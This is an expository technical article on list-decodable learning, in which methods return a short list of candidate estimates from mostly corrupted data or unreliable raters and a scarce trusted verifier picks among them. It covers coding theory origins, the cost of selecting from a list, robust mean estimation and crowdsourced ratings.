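# Returning a short list of candidates to a trusted verifier when most oversight is unreliable

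## Why a pipeline might return several answers

List-decodable learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning in which a method returns a short list of answers instead of one, with a guarantee that at least one is accurate. It suits data too unreliable for any method to safely give a single answer. For example, an online crowd may contain more careless or colluding raters than honest ones, and a network of cheap sensors may have more broken units than working ones. Training AI systems on large amounts of human or machine feedback of doubtful quality presents the same difficulty.

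An *untrusted signal* is a set of labels, ratings, scores or other data, an unknown part of which may be wrong in any way, including by design. Its *reliable fraction*, α, is the share that is good. A *trusted verifier* is a scarce source of judgment that people assume is correct, such as an expert, a small set of checked examples or a program that checks proofs. Most pipelines reduce the untrusted signal to one model, policy or answer. A pipeline can instead return a *candidate set* of several and leave the final choice to the verifier. The case for this is strongest when α is one half or less, and it starts from a simple argument about symmetry.

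### Why one answer is not enough

Suppose 1,000 thermometers measure the same room, and exactly half of them work. 500 readings are close to 10 degrees and 500 are close to 90, so either the low readings are accurate or the high ones are. The readings are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the readings gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. The average, 50 degrees, is wrong in both. More thermometers would not help, since their readings would fall into the same two groups. But the list {10, 90} contains a good answer in either case.

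In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) start from a case where real and fake data have identical distributions, except that the fake data has a very different mean. They ask whether such symmetries might be the only real obstacle. If so, a method could still narrow the answer to a few possibilities when most of the data is fake. Researchers in robust statistics, the older field that deals with outliers, mostly avoid the question by assuming that outliers are a minority.

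A smaller α allows more rivals. Suppose α is 0.1 and the data fall into ten equally large groups, far apart, each of which looks exactly like honest data. Any of the ten could be the honest one. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) points out that even perfect knowledge of the data's distribution would not reveal which. Each candidate can be close to at most one group, so a list of *s* candidates covers at most *s* groups. If each group is equally likely to be the honest one, a single answer is right at most 10% of the time, a list of five contains a good answer at most 50% of the time, and guaranteeing a good answer takes a list of ten. In general, the list needs about 1/α candidates.

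The general form of the argument appears in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017). One and the same data distribution $X$ can satisfy

$$X = \alpha X_i + (1-\alpha)E_i$$

for many different $X_i$, where $X_i$ is a possible honest part and $E_i$ is whatever remains. Any valid list must then contain an answer close to the mean of every $X_i$. In the tidy case of separate groups the list need not be longer than 1/α either, because there is no room for more than 1/α groups that each hold a share α of the data. Overlapping groups are harder, and the formal guarantees for estimating an average have to deal with them.

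The short list depends on the assumption that a share α of the examples is untouched. Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *List Learning with Attribute Noise*. In their setting the labels are all correct, but random noise of unknown strength flips the yes-or-no attributes of the examples, so almost every example is partly corrupted. Their impossibility proofs use pairs of correlated attributes that look the same to an observer whichever member of the pair is noisy. Each pair doubles the number of possible rules behind the labels, so ten pairs leave 1,024 and thirty leave about a billion. For some common kinds of rule, such as a majority vote among half of the attributes, they proved that any adequate list must grow exponentially with the number of attributes, which makes it too long to be useful to a scarce verifier.

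### From noisy channels to learning

Engineers were the first to encounter this problem. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can correct transmission errors. The receiver normally chooses the one message that best fits what arrived. Elias (1957), in *List Decoding for Noisy Channels*, let the receiver name several messages and counted the transmission as a success if the true one was among them.

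The worked example in that report has four possible messages, each coded as three binary digits. The sender transmits message 2 as 011, the channel flips the middle digit, 001 arrives, and the decoder lists messages 1, 2 and 3. This counts as a success because the list includes message 2, although the receiver has ruled out only one of the four messages. Under Elias's formula, a longer list lowers the rate of transmission. With $M$ possible messages, a list of $L$ messages and $n$ digits, the rate is $(\log_2 M - \log_2 L)/n$. In the example, the rate is about 0.14 bits per digit, compared with 0.67 for a receiver who names one message. J. M. Wozencraft found one of the two main theorems independently and published in 1958.

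Returning a list helps most clearly when an adversary chooses the errors. *Algorithmic Results in List Decoding* (Guruswami, 2006) considers codes of rate $R$, the share of the transmitted symbols that is real information. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction $(1-R)/2$ of the symbols can produce a received word halfway between two valid codewords. This is the thermometer problem again, and it keeps the fraction of errors that unique decoding can handle below one half, however much redundancy the code has. Returning a list raises the limit to almost $1-R$, twice as high, at least for codes over large alphabets. At $R = 0.2$, for instance, a receiver who must name one message can handle errors in up to 40% of the symbols, while one who may return a list can handle nearly 80%. For most error patterns the list has just one entry, and extra entries appear in the pathological cases.

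The receiver still has to pick the right answer from the list. In *List decoding with side information*, Guruswami (2003) has the sender pass a small amount of extra information over a separate, noise-free channel, which lets the receiver tell the candidates apart. The noise-free channel effectively serves as a trusted verifier.

*A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2008) brought the idea into machine learning. Its example is a set of documents on baseball, football, theoretical computer science and AI. Two documents on the same topic have similarity 1, two on different topics within sports or within computing have similarity 1/2, and all other pairs have 0. If a user wants three clusters, the algorithm could merge either the two sports or the two computing topics, and both groupings keep every document closer to its own cluster than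 to any other. Nobody has tampered with the data and the similarity scores are accurate, but they don't show which grouping the user prefers. Balcan and colleagues therefore let the algorithm propose a few clusterings, and a domain expert or an automatic test picks the best.

Charikar and colleagues carried this over to data with a dishonest majority. They also defined *semi-verified learning*, in which the learner has a large untrusted dataset and a few data points known to be good. Each model roughly converts into the other. On the order of $\log m$ verified points should be enough to choose from a list of $m$ candidates. Conversely, a method that works with $k$ verified points can be run on about $(1/\alpha)^k$ random groups of $k$ points from the untrusted data. At least one group is likely to be entirely honest, so the outputs form a valid list. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, that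 list has about a thousand candidates.

### Coverage and selection

A pipeline that returns a list and then chooses from it succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{a good candidate is on the list}) \times P(\text{it is chosen, given that it is there}).$$

The first factor is *coverage*, and Elias's definition of success counts nothing else. The second depends on the verifier.

Coverage alone does not make the final answer more accurate. The list {10, 90} has a coverage of 1, but a pipeline that then picks from it at random is right half the time, the same as if it had guessed at the start. With ten groups, a random pick from a perfect list is right one time in ten, which is also no better than guessing. The list adds no information about which group is honest. It keeps the choice open until that information arrives, and the information must come from outside the ambiguous data. A verifier that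 relies on the same untrusted ratings that produced the tie cannot resolve it.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) gives a construction in learning theory where a learner uses one part of its examples to recover a short list of possible codewords, but cannot narrow the list further with that part. It needs a second part of the examples to pick the right codeword with high probability.

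Extra candidates can only raise coverage, so the best list would be as long as possible if the verifier made no mistakes and used no resources. Real verifiers make mistakes, and each wrong candidate is another chance to make one. Choosing from the candidate set also takes trusted labels, expert hours or computation. The amount required, called the *selection cost*, varies greatly with the kind of check.

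### When one label scores every candidate

Suppose an expert labels $n$ images to test $m$ image classifiers. Running the classifiers on an image takes almost no compute, so each labelled image can test all $m$ of them, which makes it a *shared check*. How many labels does it take to find a classifier close to the best one?

Start with a single classifier. Let $p$ be its true error rate and $\hat p$ the error rate that it shows on the $n$ images. An inequality due to Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, limits the chance of a misleading test:

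$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The probability that at least one of $m$ events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So the chance that *any* of the $m$ measured rates is off by $t$ or more is at most $2me^{-2nt^2}$. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

With that many labels, all $m$ measured rates are within $t$ of the true rates with probability at least $1-\delta$. When they are, the classifier with the lowest measured rate has a true rate at most $2t$ above that of the best classifier. This is because its true rate is at most $t$ above its measured rate, its measured rate is no higher than the best classifier's, and the best classifier's measured rate is at most $t$ above its true rate.

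For $t = 0.05$ and δ = 0.05, ten candidates need about 1,200 labels and 1,000 candidates need about 2,120. Each tenfold increase in the list adds only about 460 labels. Precision has a much larger effect, since halving $t$ quadruples the number of labels, to about 4,800 for ten candidates. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, gets the same guarantee with slightly fewer labels, about 1,080 for ten candidates and 1,980 for 1,000, by guarding only against the errors that matter, which are a candidate looking better than it is and the best candidate looking worse than it is. The number of trusted points also grows with the logarithm of the list's length when the candidates are estimates of an average. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, choose from a list of $L$ estimates with on the order of $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ trusted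 points, for an error of at most ε.

Even when candidates share checks, a pipeline needs untrusted data to narrow all possible models to a short list. Without it, every possible model would be a candidate. Sutherland calculates how many trusted labels that would require for neural networks that fit in 100 megabytes. There are $2^{800{,}000{,}000}$ such networks, and although the bound grows only with the logarithm of that number, it still requires about 28 billion labels to get within 20 percentage points of the best network with a probability of one half. For a list of 1,000 networks, the same guarantee requires 380 labels. The 28 billion figure overstates the real need because the bound ignores the fact that similar networks make similar errors.

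The calculation holds only if the labels are correct, the images are a random sample of the kind that the chosen classifier will later classify, and the candidates are fixed before anyone uses the labels. If the pipeline trains the classifiers on the same trusted images, their measured error rates are too low and the guarantee no longer holds.

### When each candidate needs its own check

Reading a proof is a *separate check* because the expert learns whether that proof is correct but usually little about the others on the list. If exactly one of $m$ proofs is correct and nothing indicates where to start, the expert reads $(m+1)/2$ proofs on average to find it, which is 5.5 for a list of ten and about 500 for a list of 1,000. If none is correct, the expert has to read them all to find that out.

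Even more checks are needed when a single check is only weak evidence, as when the candidates are policies and each trial runs one policy once, with success depending partly on luck. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved that finding one of $m$ options within ε of the best, with probability $1-\delta$, takes on the order of $(m/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ trials in the worst case. No strategy for allocating the trials can remove the factor $m$. Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer (2020), in *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm*, describe an algorithm whose number of trials approaches $\frac{m}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln(1/\delta)$ as $m$ grows.

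For comparison with the classifiers, ε is 0.1, which matches the earlier guarantee of $2t$, and δ stays at 0.05. For 1,000 candidates, the formula from Hassidim and colleagues gives about 150,000 trials, compared with 2,120 labels for shared checks. For 10,000 candidates, it gives 1.5 million trials, compared with about 2,580 labels.

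## Estimating an average when most of the data is corrupted

The theory of candidate sets is most complete for the simple task of estimating an average. In the version that Charikar and colleagues study, a dataset has $n$ points, each consisting of $d$ numbers. The good points, $\alpha n$ of them, are independent draws from a distribution $p^*$, and the learner must estimate its mean, μ. The other $(1-\alpha)n$ points can be anything, and an adversary may choose them after seeing the good ones. The learner is given α, or a lower bound on it, but is not told which points are good.

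When α is 0.1, thirty points picked at random include a good one 96% of the time. They would still be nearly useless as candidates, because in high dimensions even a good point lies far from the mean. If the good data has standard deviation σ in every direction, a typical good point is about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from μ, which is 100σ when $d$ is 10,000. Averaging many good points would cancel these deviations, but the good points are not labeled. A useful method has to keep the error from growing with $d$.

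### Two models and how to convert between them

Charikar and colleagues call a problem *(m, ε) list-decodably solvable* if an efficient algorithm can return at most $m$ answers, at least one with error at most ε. In their semi-verified model, the learner also gets $k$ verified points, drawn independently from $p^*$, and must return a single answer.

Chen and colleagues use trusted points to choose a candidate from the list by running a tournament. Suppose the good data is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and one of $m$ candidates, $a$, is within ε of μ. For every pair of candidates at least 4ε apart, they project the trusted points onto the line through the two, and the candidate on the same side of the midpoint as the average wins the match. When $a$ plays, the midpoint is at least 2ε from $a$ and the projection of μ is at most ε from $a$, so the projection of μ falls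 on $a$'s side with at least ε to spare. The average of $N$ trusted points misses by that much in the wrong direction with probability at most $e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $a$ plays fewer than $m$ matches, the union bound implies that it loses at least one with probability below $me^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$, and on the order of $\log m/\varepsilon^2$ trusted points make this small. If $a$ wins all its matches, any other unbeaten candidate must be within 4ε of $a$, because $a$ beat all those farther away, and is therefore within 5ε of μ. The trusted points are shared checks, because each is used in every match.

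The opposite conversion runs a semi-verified method on many random groups of $k$ untrusted points, treating each group as if it were verified, and lists the results. With $(1/\alpha)^k$ groups, the chance that at least one is entirely good is about 63%, and tripling the number of groups raises it to about 95%. The list grows very quickly with $k$, so replacing ten verified points at α = 0.1 takes about ten billion guesses.

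Charikar and colleagues use that rapid growth to prove lower bounds on how much verified data is needed. If every adequate list for some problem has at least $m$ entries, then no method can solve the problem with many fewer than $\log m/\log(1/\alpha)$ verified points, because guessing those points would produce an adequate list with fewer than $m$ entries.

### Why about 1/α candidates are enough

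An adversary can arrange the data so that a huge number of groups of $\alpha n$ points might be the good one. The list can stay short because most of these groups have nearly the same mean.

Charikar and colleagues make this precise by defining stability. A group of $\alpha n$ points is stable if the mean of any $\frac12\alpha^2 n$ of its members is within some distance $s$ of the whole group's mean. If two stable groups share at least $\frac12\alpha^2 n$ points, the mean of the shared points is within $s$ of both group means. The two group means are then at most $2s$ apart, so one candidate can stand for both. Stable groups whose means are more than $2s$ apart must therefore share fewer than $\frac12\alpha^2 n$ points.

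Only a few such groups fit into the data. Adding up the sizes of $k$ groups gives $k\alpha n$, and subtracting the overlap of every pair leaves a lower limit on the number of distinct points, which cannot exceed $n$:

$$k\alpha n-\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha^2 n}{2}\;\le\; n.$$

With α = 0.1, 17 groups would contain at least $1.02n$ distinct points, so there can be at most 16 groups. In general there are at most 2/α.

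This suggests a procedure that repeatedly adds to the list a stable group sharing at most $\frac12\alpha^2 n$ points with each group already listed, and stops when no such group remains. The good data is itself a stable group, so at the end it is either on the list or shares more than $\frac12\alpha^2 n$ points with a listed group. That overlap is enough to put the listed group's mean within $2s$ of the good data's mean.

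The value of $s$ depends on how spread out the good data is and on the size of the common part, which can be as small as a fraction α/2 of the good data. If the good data has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the mean of any fraction β of it is at most $\sigma/\sqrt\beta$ from the overall mean, because a larger distance would push the standard deviation above σ. Setting β to α/2 gives $s=\sigma\sqrt{2/\alpha}$, or about 4.5σ at α = 0.1. Gaussian data has thinner tails, so $s$ is smaller. At α = 0.1, the most extreme 5% on one side of a Gaussian has a mean only 2.06σ from the centre, and as α shrinks this distance grows like $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$, far more slowly than $1/\sqrt\alpha$.

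The procedure is computationally infeasible because it has to search through all groups of $\alpha n$ points. A dataset of 1,000 points has more than $10^{139}$ groups of 100.

### An algorithm that avoids the search

Charikar and colleagues replace the search with a convex optimization problem, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in $n$ and $d$. Their method covers a wide range of learning tasks. For averages, it starts from a region of radius $r$ that contains μ, and the learner gives every data point $x_i$ its own estimate of the mean, $w_i$. It then minimizes

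$$\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\|w_i-x_i\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(Y),$$

where all the $w_i$ must lie inside the ellipse $\{w: w^\top Y^{-1}w\le 1\}$. The weights $c_i$ start at 1, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mathrm{tr}(Y)$ is the sum of the squares of the ellipse's half-axes. Without the penalty, every $w_i$ would simply equal $x_i$. The penalty squeezes the estimates into a small ellipse, and a bad point can affect the estimate of a good point only by changing the shape of that ellipse.

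A few extreme points could still stretch the ellipse, so the learner next finds them and reduces their weights. For each point, it computes the best-fitting average of the estimates of at least $\alpha n/2$ points. This average fits a good point almost as well as the point's own $w_i$, because many other good points resemble it. The fit is much worse for a point that stretched the ellipse by itself. The learner reduces each point's weight by a fraction proportional to this loss of fit, so the point with the largest loss gets zero weight. It then solves the problem again and repeats until $\mathrm{tr}(Y)$ is at most $6r^2/\alpha$.

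Good points also lose some weight. As long as the ellipse is above the limit, they account for at most a fraction $\alpha/2$ of the weight that each round removes. The weights sum to $n$ at the start, so the good points lose at most $\alpha n/2$ in total, half of their starting weight.

At this stage, the estimates belonging to most good points are within roughly $\sqrt{\sigma r/\sqrt\alpha}$ of μ. This bound grows with $r$, so the estimates are poor if the learner started with only a vague idea of where μ lies. To remove the dependence on $r$, the learner splits the estimates into clusters with a random partition that keeps the good ones together with probability 7/8, then repeats the first two steps inside each cluster, where $r$ is smaller. It does this for many random partitions and keeps, for each point, an estimate that at least half of the runs roughly agree on. Each round halves the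 radius until it is near $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, where $\sqrt{\sigma r/\sqrt\alpha}$ equals $r$ and another round would not improve the estimates.

Finally, the learner picks centres that are far apart and each have nearly $\alpha n$ estimates close by. These centres form the list. The groups of estimates around them do not overlap, so the list has at most about $1/\alpha$ entries.

Given at least $d/\alpha$ data points, the list has $O(1/\alpha)$ candidates, and with high probability the best of them is within

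$$O\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}\right)$$

of μ. At α = 0.1 this is about 5.5σ with constants ignored, whether $d$ is 10 or 10,000. The good data needs only a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. When α is at least 0.51, a single candidate is enough. Nothing in the algorithm marks one group as the good one, so if the data contains several honest populations, the list has an approximate mean for each population that makes up at least a share α.

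Clustering works because the squared distance curves upward in every direction, so a low loss implies a small distance from μ. For losses without that property, Charikar and colleagues stop once the ellipse is small and use verified data to choose a point inside it. One verified point is sometimes enough. For a standard linear classification problem, however, the guarantee is empty, because the bound on the error is no better than the loss of a classifier that gives every label a probability of one half.

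### A longer list for a smaller error

An error of several standard deviations can be reduced when the good data is Gaussian and its covariance is known. The learner can then rescale the data so that σ is 1 in every direction, and later algorithms return $O(1/\alpha)$ candidates with an error on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$, which is about 1.5 at α = 0.1, ignoring constants. No list whose length is polynomial in 1/α can improve on this rate. The overlap argument can't improve on it either, because the group it matches with the good data might contain only the most extreme few percent of that data.

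Chen and colleagues asked how much longer the list must be to keep the error within any ε the learner chooses, however small. Before their work, nobody knew whether the list had to grow with $d$.

The first case is unlimited data, where the learner sees the exact distribution $D$ of good and bad points together. A possible mean $\mu'$ is *α-consistent* if $D$ is everywhere at least α times as dense as a bell curve centered at $\mu'$. Any such $\mu'$ might be the true mean, so the list needs a candidate within ε of each. The learner builds the list by repeatedly adding a consistent mean that is more than ε away from everything already listed, until none remain.

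The adversary can make this list long, because bell curves that are close together overlap and can share data. Suppose half of the data forms a bell curve around the origin. For a second centre at distance 2ε to be consistent, a fraction α of the data must form a bell curve around it. The half around the origin already supplies most of that, so the adversary only has to add points on the far side. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, these points make up about 0.46% of the data. The adversary controls the other half of the data, which is enough for 107 false centres in mutually perpendicular directions. These centres are 1.41 apart, so no candidate can be within 0.5 of two of them, and the list needs at least 107 entries. If each centre needed a separate tenth of the data, there could be only ten. Halving ε to 0.25 reduces the data added per centre so much that the same construction supports about 27,000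 centres, given enough dimensions.

There is a limit to this. Take $l$ consistent means, and let $q_i$ be the probability that a draw from the bell curve around the $i$th of them lands closer to that mean than to any of the others. The regions of closest points do not overlap, and $D$ puts a probability of at least $\alpha q_i$ on the $i$th region, so

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^l q_i\le 1.$$

When the means are very far apart, each $q_i$ is at least one half and $l$ is at most 2/α, which is the short list again. For means that are only ε apart, the $q_i$ are smaller and more of them fit. Chen and colleagues prove that the $q_i$ cannot be too small, using a theorem on how much probability a region gains under a bell curve when its boundary moves outward. In the simplest case, where the means are arranged evenly, the sum of the $q_i$ is at least about $e^{c\varepsilon\sqrt{\log l}}$ for some constant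 $c$. It can be at most 1/α, so

$$\log l\le \frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{c^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Most of the work in the proof goes into uneven arrangements, which turn out to obey the same kind of limit. The shortest adequate list therefore has a length of

$$L=\exp\!\left(\Theta\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right),$$

where Θ stands for a quantity that is correct up to constant factors. The number of dimensions does not appear in it.

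### How many trusted points the list saves

A learner with only $N$ trusted points would average them, which gives an expected squared error of $d/N$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires about $d/\varepsilon^2$ trusted points. With the list, on the order of $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ are enough.

If α is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, then, ignoring constants, $\log L$ is $(2.303)^2/0.25$, or about 21.2. The list therefore has about 1.6 billion entries, and choosing from it takes about 85 trusted points. Using trusted data alone would take $4d$ points, which is 4,000 when there are 1,000 dimensions. With that many dimensions, a plain average of the 85 points would be off by about 3.4 instead of 0.5.

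Both formulas contain the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the list helps whenever $d$ is larger than $\log L$, which is about 21 in this example. In effect, the untrusted data reduces the number of unknowns from $d$ to $\log L$. The table covers other values, again without constants.

| α | Error ε | Length of the list | Trusted points with the list | Trusted points alone | List pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
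| 0.1 | 1 | 200 | 5 | $d$ | $d$ = 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 billion | 85 | $4d$ | $d$ = 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | $7\times10^{36}$ | 1,360 | $16d$ | $d$ = 85 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | $10^{230}$ | 53,000 | $100d$ | $d$ = 530 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | $7\times10^{36}$ | 340 | $4d$ | $d$ = 85 |

Halving the error requires sixteen times as many trusted points with the list, but only four times as many without it. The list is therefore most useful when the data has many dimensions and a moderate error is acceptable.

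By the guessing argument, any method needs at least about $\log L/\log(1/\alpha)$ trusted points. Here that is 21.2/2.3, or about 9, so a cleverer method might manage with far fewer than 85.

These figures show how the requirements grow, but they are too rough for planning. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the adversary's construction forces a list of 107 entries, and the formula without its constant gives 1.6 billion, so the true minimum list size could be far from either number. The tournament raises the requirements further because its winner is guaranteed only to be within five times the list's error. A final error of 0.5 would therefore call for a list accurate to 0.1. According to the table, that would take 53,000 trusted points, and the list would be worthwhile only above about 13,000 dimensions. A selection method with a tighter guarantee might avoid much of this increase.

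### What the guarantee depends on

The assumption that the learner knows the covariance is essential. Charikar and colleagues consider Gaussian good data whose standard deviation is at most 1 in every direction but otherwise unknown. Suppose the observed data is a single bell curve around the origin. A slightly narrower bell curve with a shifted centre can fit entirely underneath it, so the adversary can make every direction suspect without adding any data beyond that single curve. At α = 0.1, they prove that even a list of $2^{d-1}$ candidates misses the true mean by at least 0.32 half of the time. Their lower bound for the semi-verified model then implies that with 1,000 dimensions, an error below 0.32 takes at least about 300 trusted points, and this minimum grows in proportion to $d$. The dimension-free list of Chen and colleagues is possible only because the width of the good data is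 known exactly, and a shifted bell curve of that width rises above the observed curve on the far side.

Real data is rarely Gaussian, and its covariance usually has to be estimated from the same unreliable points. If the learner knows only an upper bound on the spread, it gets the weaker guarantee of order $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$. The trusted points must also come from the same distribution as the good data. If experts verify only cases that are easy to verify, the tournament will favour the candidate closest to the mean of those cases.

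Running time is an even bigger obstacle for the accurate list. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues starts from a coarse list of $O(1/\alpha)$ candidates. Around each candidate, it finds a lower-dimensional subspace that nearly contains μ, tries every point on a fine grid in that subspace, and keeps the points that could be the centre of an α share of the data. For fixed α and ε, its running time is polynomial in $d$. But it needs on the order of $d^{O(\log L)}+e^{L}$ untrusted points, and its running time is doubly exponential in $\log^2(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. In the worked example, $e^L$ has about 700 million digits. The number of trusted points, 85, is therefore a measure of how much information is missing from the untrusted data, and no existing computer could run the algorithm that exploits this.

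In this field, the data often permit a good estimate that no known algorithm can find in polynomial time. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such gaps, including some in robust estimation. There is no such gap for lists with an error of order $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, because the convex method of Charikar and colleagues produces them in polynomial time.

### When some points are more reliable than others

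So far, the learner has had no reason to trust one untrusted point more than another, but often it does. For example, a medical dataset may combine records from several hospitals, some of which are known to make more errors. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study a model in which an adversary has probability $\lambda_i$ of being able to replace point $i$, and the learner knows $\lambda_i$ at least to within a constant factor.

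Their basic method discards every point whose rate is above some threshold $t$ and applies a standard robust estimator to the rest. If $N(t)$ points remain and the good data is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the squared error is on the order of

$$\min_{t}\left(\frac{d}{N(t)}+t^2\right),$$

provided that this quantity is small. The first term is the random error of an average over $N(t)$ points, and the second is the damage that an adversary can do at a corruption rate of $t$.

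Suppose $d$ is 1 and the learner has 100 points with a corruption rate of 1% and a million with a rate of 30%. Using only the 100 cleaner points gives a squared error of about 0.01, and adding the million raises it to about 0.09, so the learner should discard the million. If the million points had a rate of 5%, using all the points would reduce the squared error to about 0.0025.

In one dimension, no method can beat this rule by more than a constant factor. To see why, suppose the learner has to decide whether the mean is $+\delta$ or $-\delta$, for some small $\delta$. If a point's corruption rate is above about $\delta$, the adversary can choose the replacements so that the point has the same distribution in both cases, which makes it useless for deciding between them. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove a similar result for data confined to a ball, in any number of dimensions.

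For Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions, their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$, and the semi-verified model shows that discarding points is not always best. Suppose 85 points have a corruption rate of zero and all the others have a rate of 0.9. A learner who discards the others has a squared error of $d/85$, which grows without limit as $d$ increases. But the discarded points can narrow the mean down to a list of candidates, and with that list the error stays bounded. In one dimension the two results do not conflict, because a list does not reduce the number of trusted points needed.

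Chaudhuri and colleagues also tried giving each point its own weight instead of keeping or discarding it. In preliminary tests on synthetic data, this sometimes gave smaller errors than the threshold, but the proven guarantee is the same for both. They conclude that a full account of the high-dimensional case will need new measures of robustness.

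## Learning from raters when most are unreliable

Human feedback is harder to sort than the points in the averaging problem because each rater sees only a small part of the material. If a website has a million reviews to grade and each volunteer grades fifty, two honest volunteers will usually have no reviews in common, so a learner cannot check directly whether they agree.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies this problem with a manager as the trusted verifier. In the simplest version, $n$ raters grade $n$ items, each with a true quality between 0 and 1. At least $\alpha n$ raters are reliable, meaning their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others can collude, and they know how the reliable raters behave. The manager wants to find the best $\beta n$ items, and grades a few random ones after the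 raters have finished.

### What the manager has to check

If α is below one half, the manager must grade some items personally. Suppose a quarter of the raters are honest. An adversary can divide the rest into three teams, each of which copies the honest raters' pattern of ratings but applies it to shuffled items. Where the honest raters praise item 17, one team praises item 402 and another praises item 88. All four groups are the same size and equally consistent, so only the manager's own grades can show which group is honest.

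The algorithm starts from a large, almost empty table of ratings, with a row for each rater and a column for each item. For every rater, it estimates which items that person would put in the top fraction β. It fits these estimates to the observed ratings as closely as possible while limiting their nuclear norm, a quantity that stays small when all the rows can be built from a few patterns. Honest raters share the same top items, so their rows can be identical and add little to the norm. The algorithm also caps the number of top items in each row. Without the cap, a spammer who gave half of all items the highest grade would have more influence than an honest rater who gave it to only a tenth of them.

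The algorithm then uses the manager's grades to score every row, and averages the $\alpha n$ highest-scoring rows to decide which items to select. At most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of $\alpha n$ raters can exist, so the rows effectively form a short list of candidates, and each of the manager's grades helps check every candidate.

With 99% probability, the selected items have an average quality at most ε below that of the true best items, provided that each rater and the manager supply on the order of

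$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

ratings respectively. Neither number grows with $n$, so a manager with ten million items has no more to check than one with a hundred thousand.

The raters' share of the work is much less practical. If α, β and ε are all 0.1, the formulas without their constants give about 6,900 ratings for the manager and 100 million for each rater. Even with α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, each rater needs about 20,000 ratings and the manager about 160. Steinhardt and colleagues think the requirement for raters can probably be lowered, and the formula they hope for would give about 2,300 ratings per rater in the first example. The manager's number is already close to the minimum when α is no larger than β.

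### A reliable minority of one in sixteen

Meister and Valiant (2018), in *A Data Prism*, need only a handful of answers from each rater, but a huge number of raters. There are $n$ items, each either true or false, and every rater judges $r$ of them, chosen at random. A fraction α of the raters are good, and each of their answers is wrong with probability at most $p$, independently of the rest. The learner also knows the true values of a constant number of random items. It can then recover all but a small fraction ε of the $n$ values, provided that

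$$\alpha>\frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

This comes from considering one set of $r$ items and all the raters who judged exactly that set. Each rater's answers form one of $2^r$ possible patterns. A randomly chosen rater is good with probability α, and a good rater gets all $r$ answers right with probability at least $(1-p)^r$, so the true pattern has a share of at least $\alpha(1-p)^r$. Under the condition, this is more than $1/2^r$, the average share of a pattern. The learner can therefore rule out every pattern whose share is average or lower, and at least one such pattern exists because the shares cannot all be above average.

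Suppose good raters make no mistakes and $r$ is 4. There are 16 patterns, so the threshold is 1/16, or 6.25%. If 1,600 people judge the same four items and exactly 100 are good, the other 1,500 can split evenly among the 15 false patterns. Every pattern then gets 100 votes, and the votes give no information about which pattern is true. But if 150 are good, the true pattern gets at least 150 votes. The remaining 1,450 raters can give 101 votes to each of 14 false patterns, but that leaves only 36 for the last one, so the learner can rule it out. The learner can rule out one pattern for every set of four items, and 1,000 items contain about 41 billion such sets.

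The table gives the share of good raters that the learner needs for other values.

| Items per rater | No errors | 10% errors | 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 67% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 44% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 9.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.28% | 1.7% |

If each rater judges only one item, most raters must be good. Each additional answer from the same rater helps because it links that rater's judgments together, so a liar has to choose among many more combinations of answers.

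The learner needs enough raters for every set of items. The first version of Meister and Valiant's paper (2017) required more than $n^r$ raters. The 2018 version reduces this to about $n^{\log_{2-2p}(1/\alpha)}$, which is still about nine billion for 1,000 items, error-free good raters and α = 0.1. A nearly linear number of evaluations is enough against a weaker adversary, whose answers on each set of items do not depend on which evaluations the learner collected. The 2017 version left open whether some method could combine short questionnaires with a moderate number of raters.

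### Rival accounts of the truth

Ruling out patterns can leave more than one account of the truth. If half of the raters call every item true and the other half call every item false, no rater gives different answers to any two items. Two accounts then fit the data, one in which every item is true and one in which every item is false. A trusted value for any single item is enough to choose between them.

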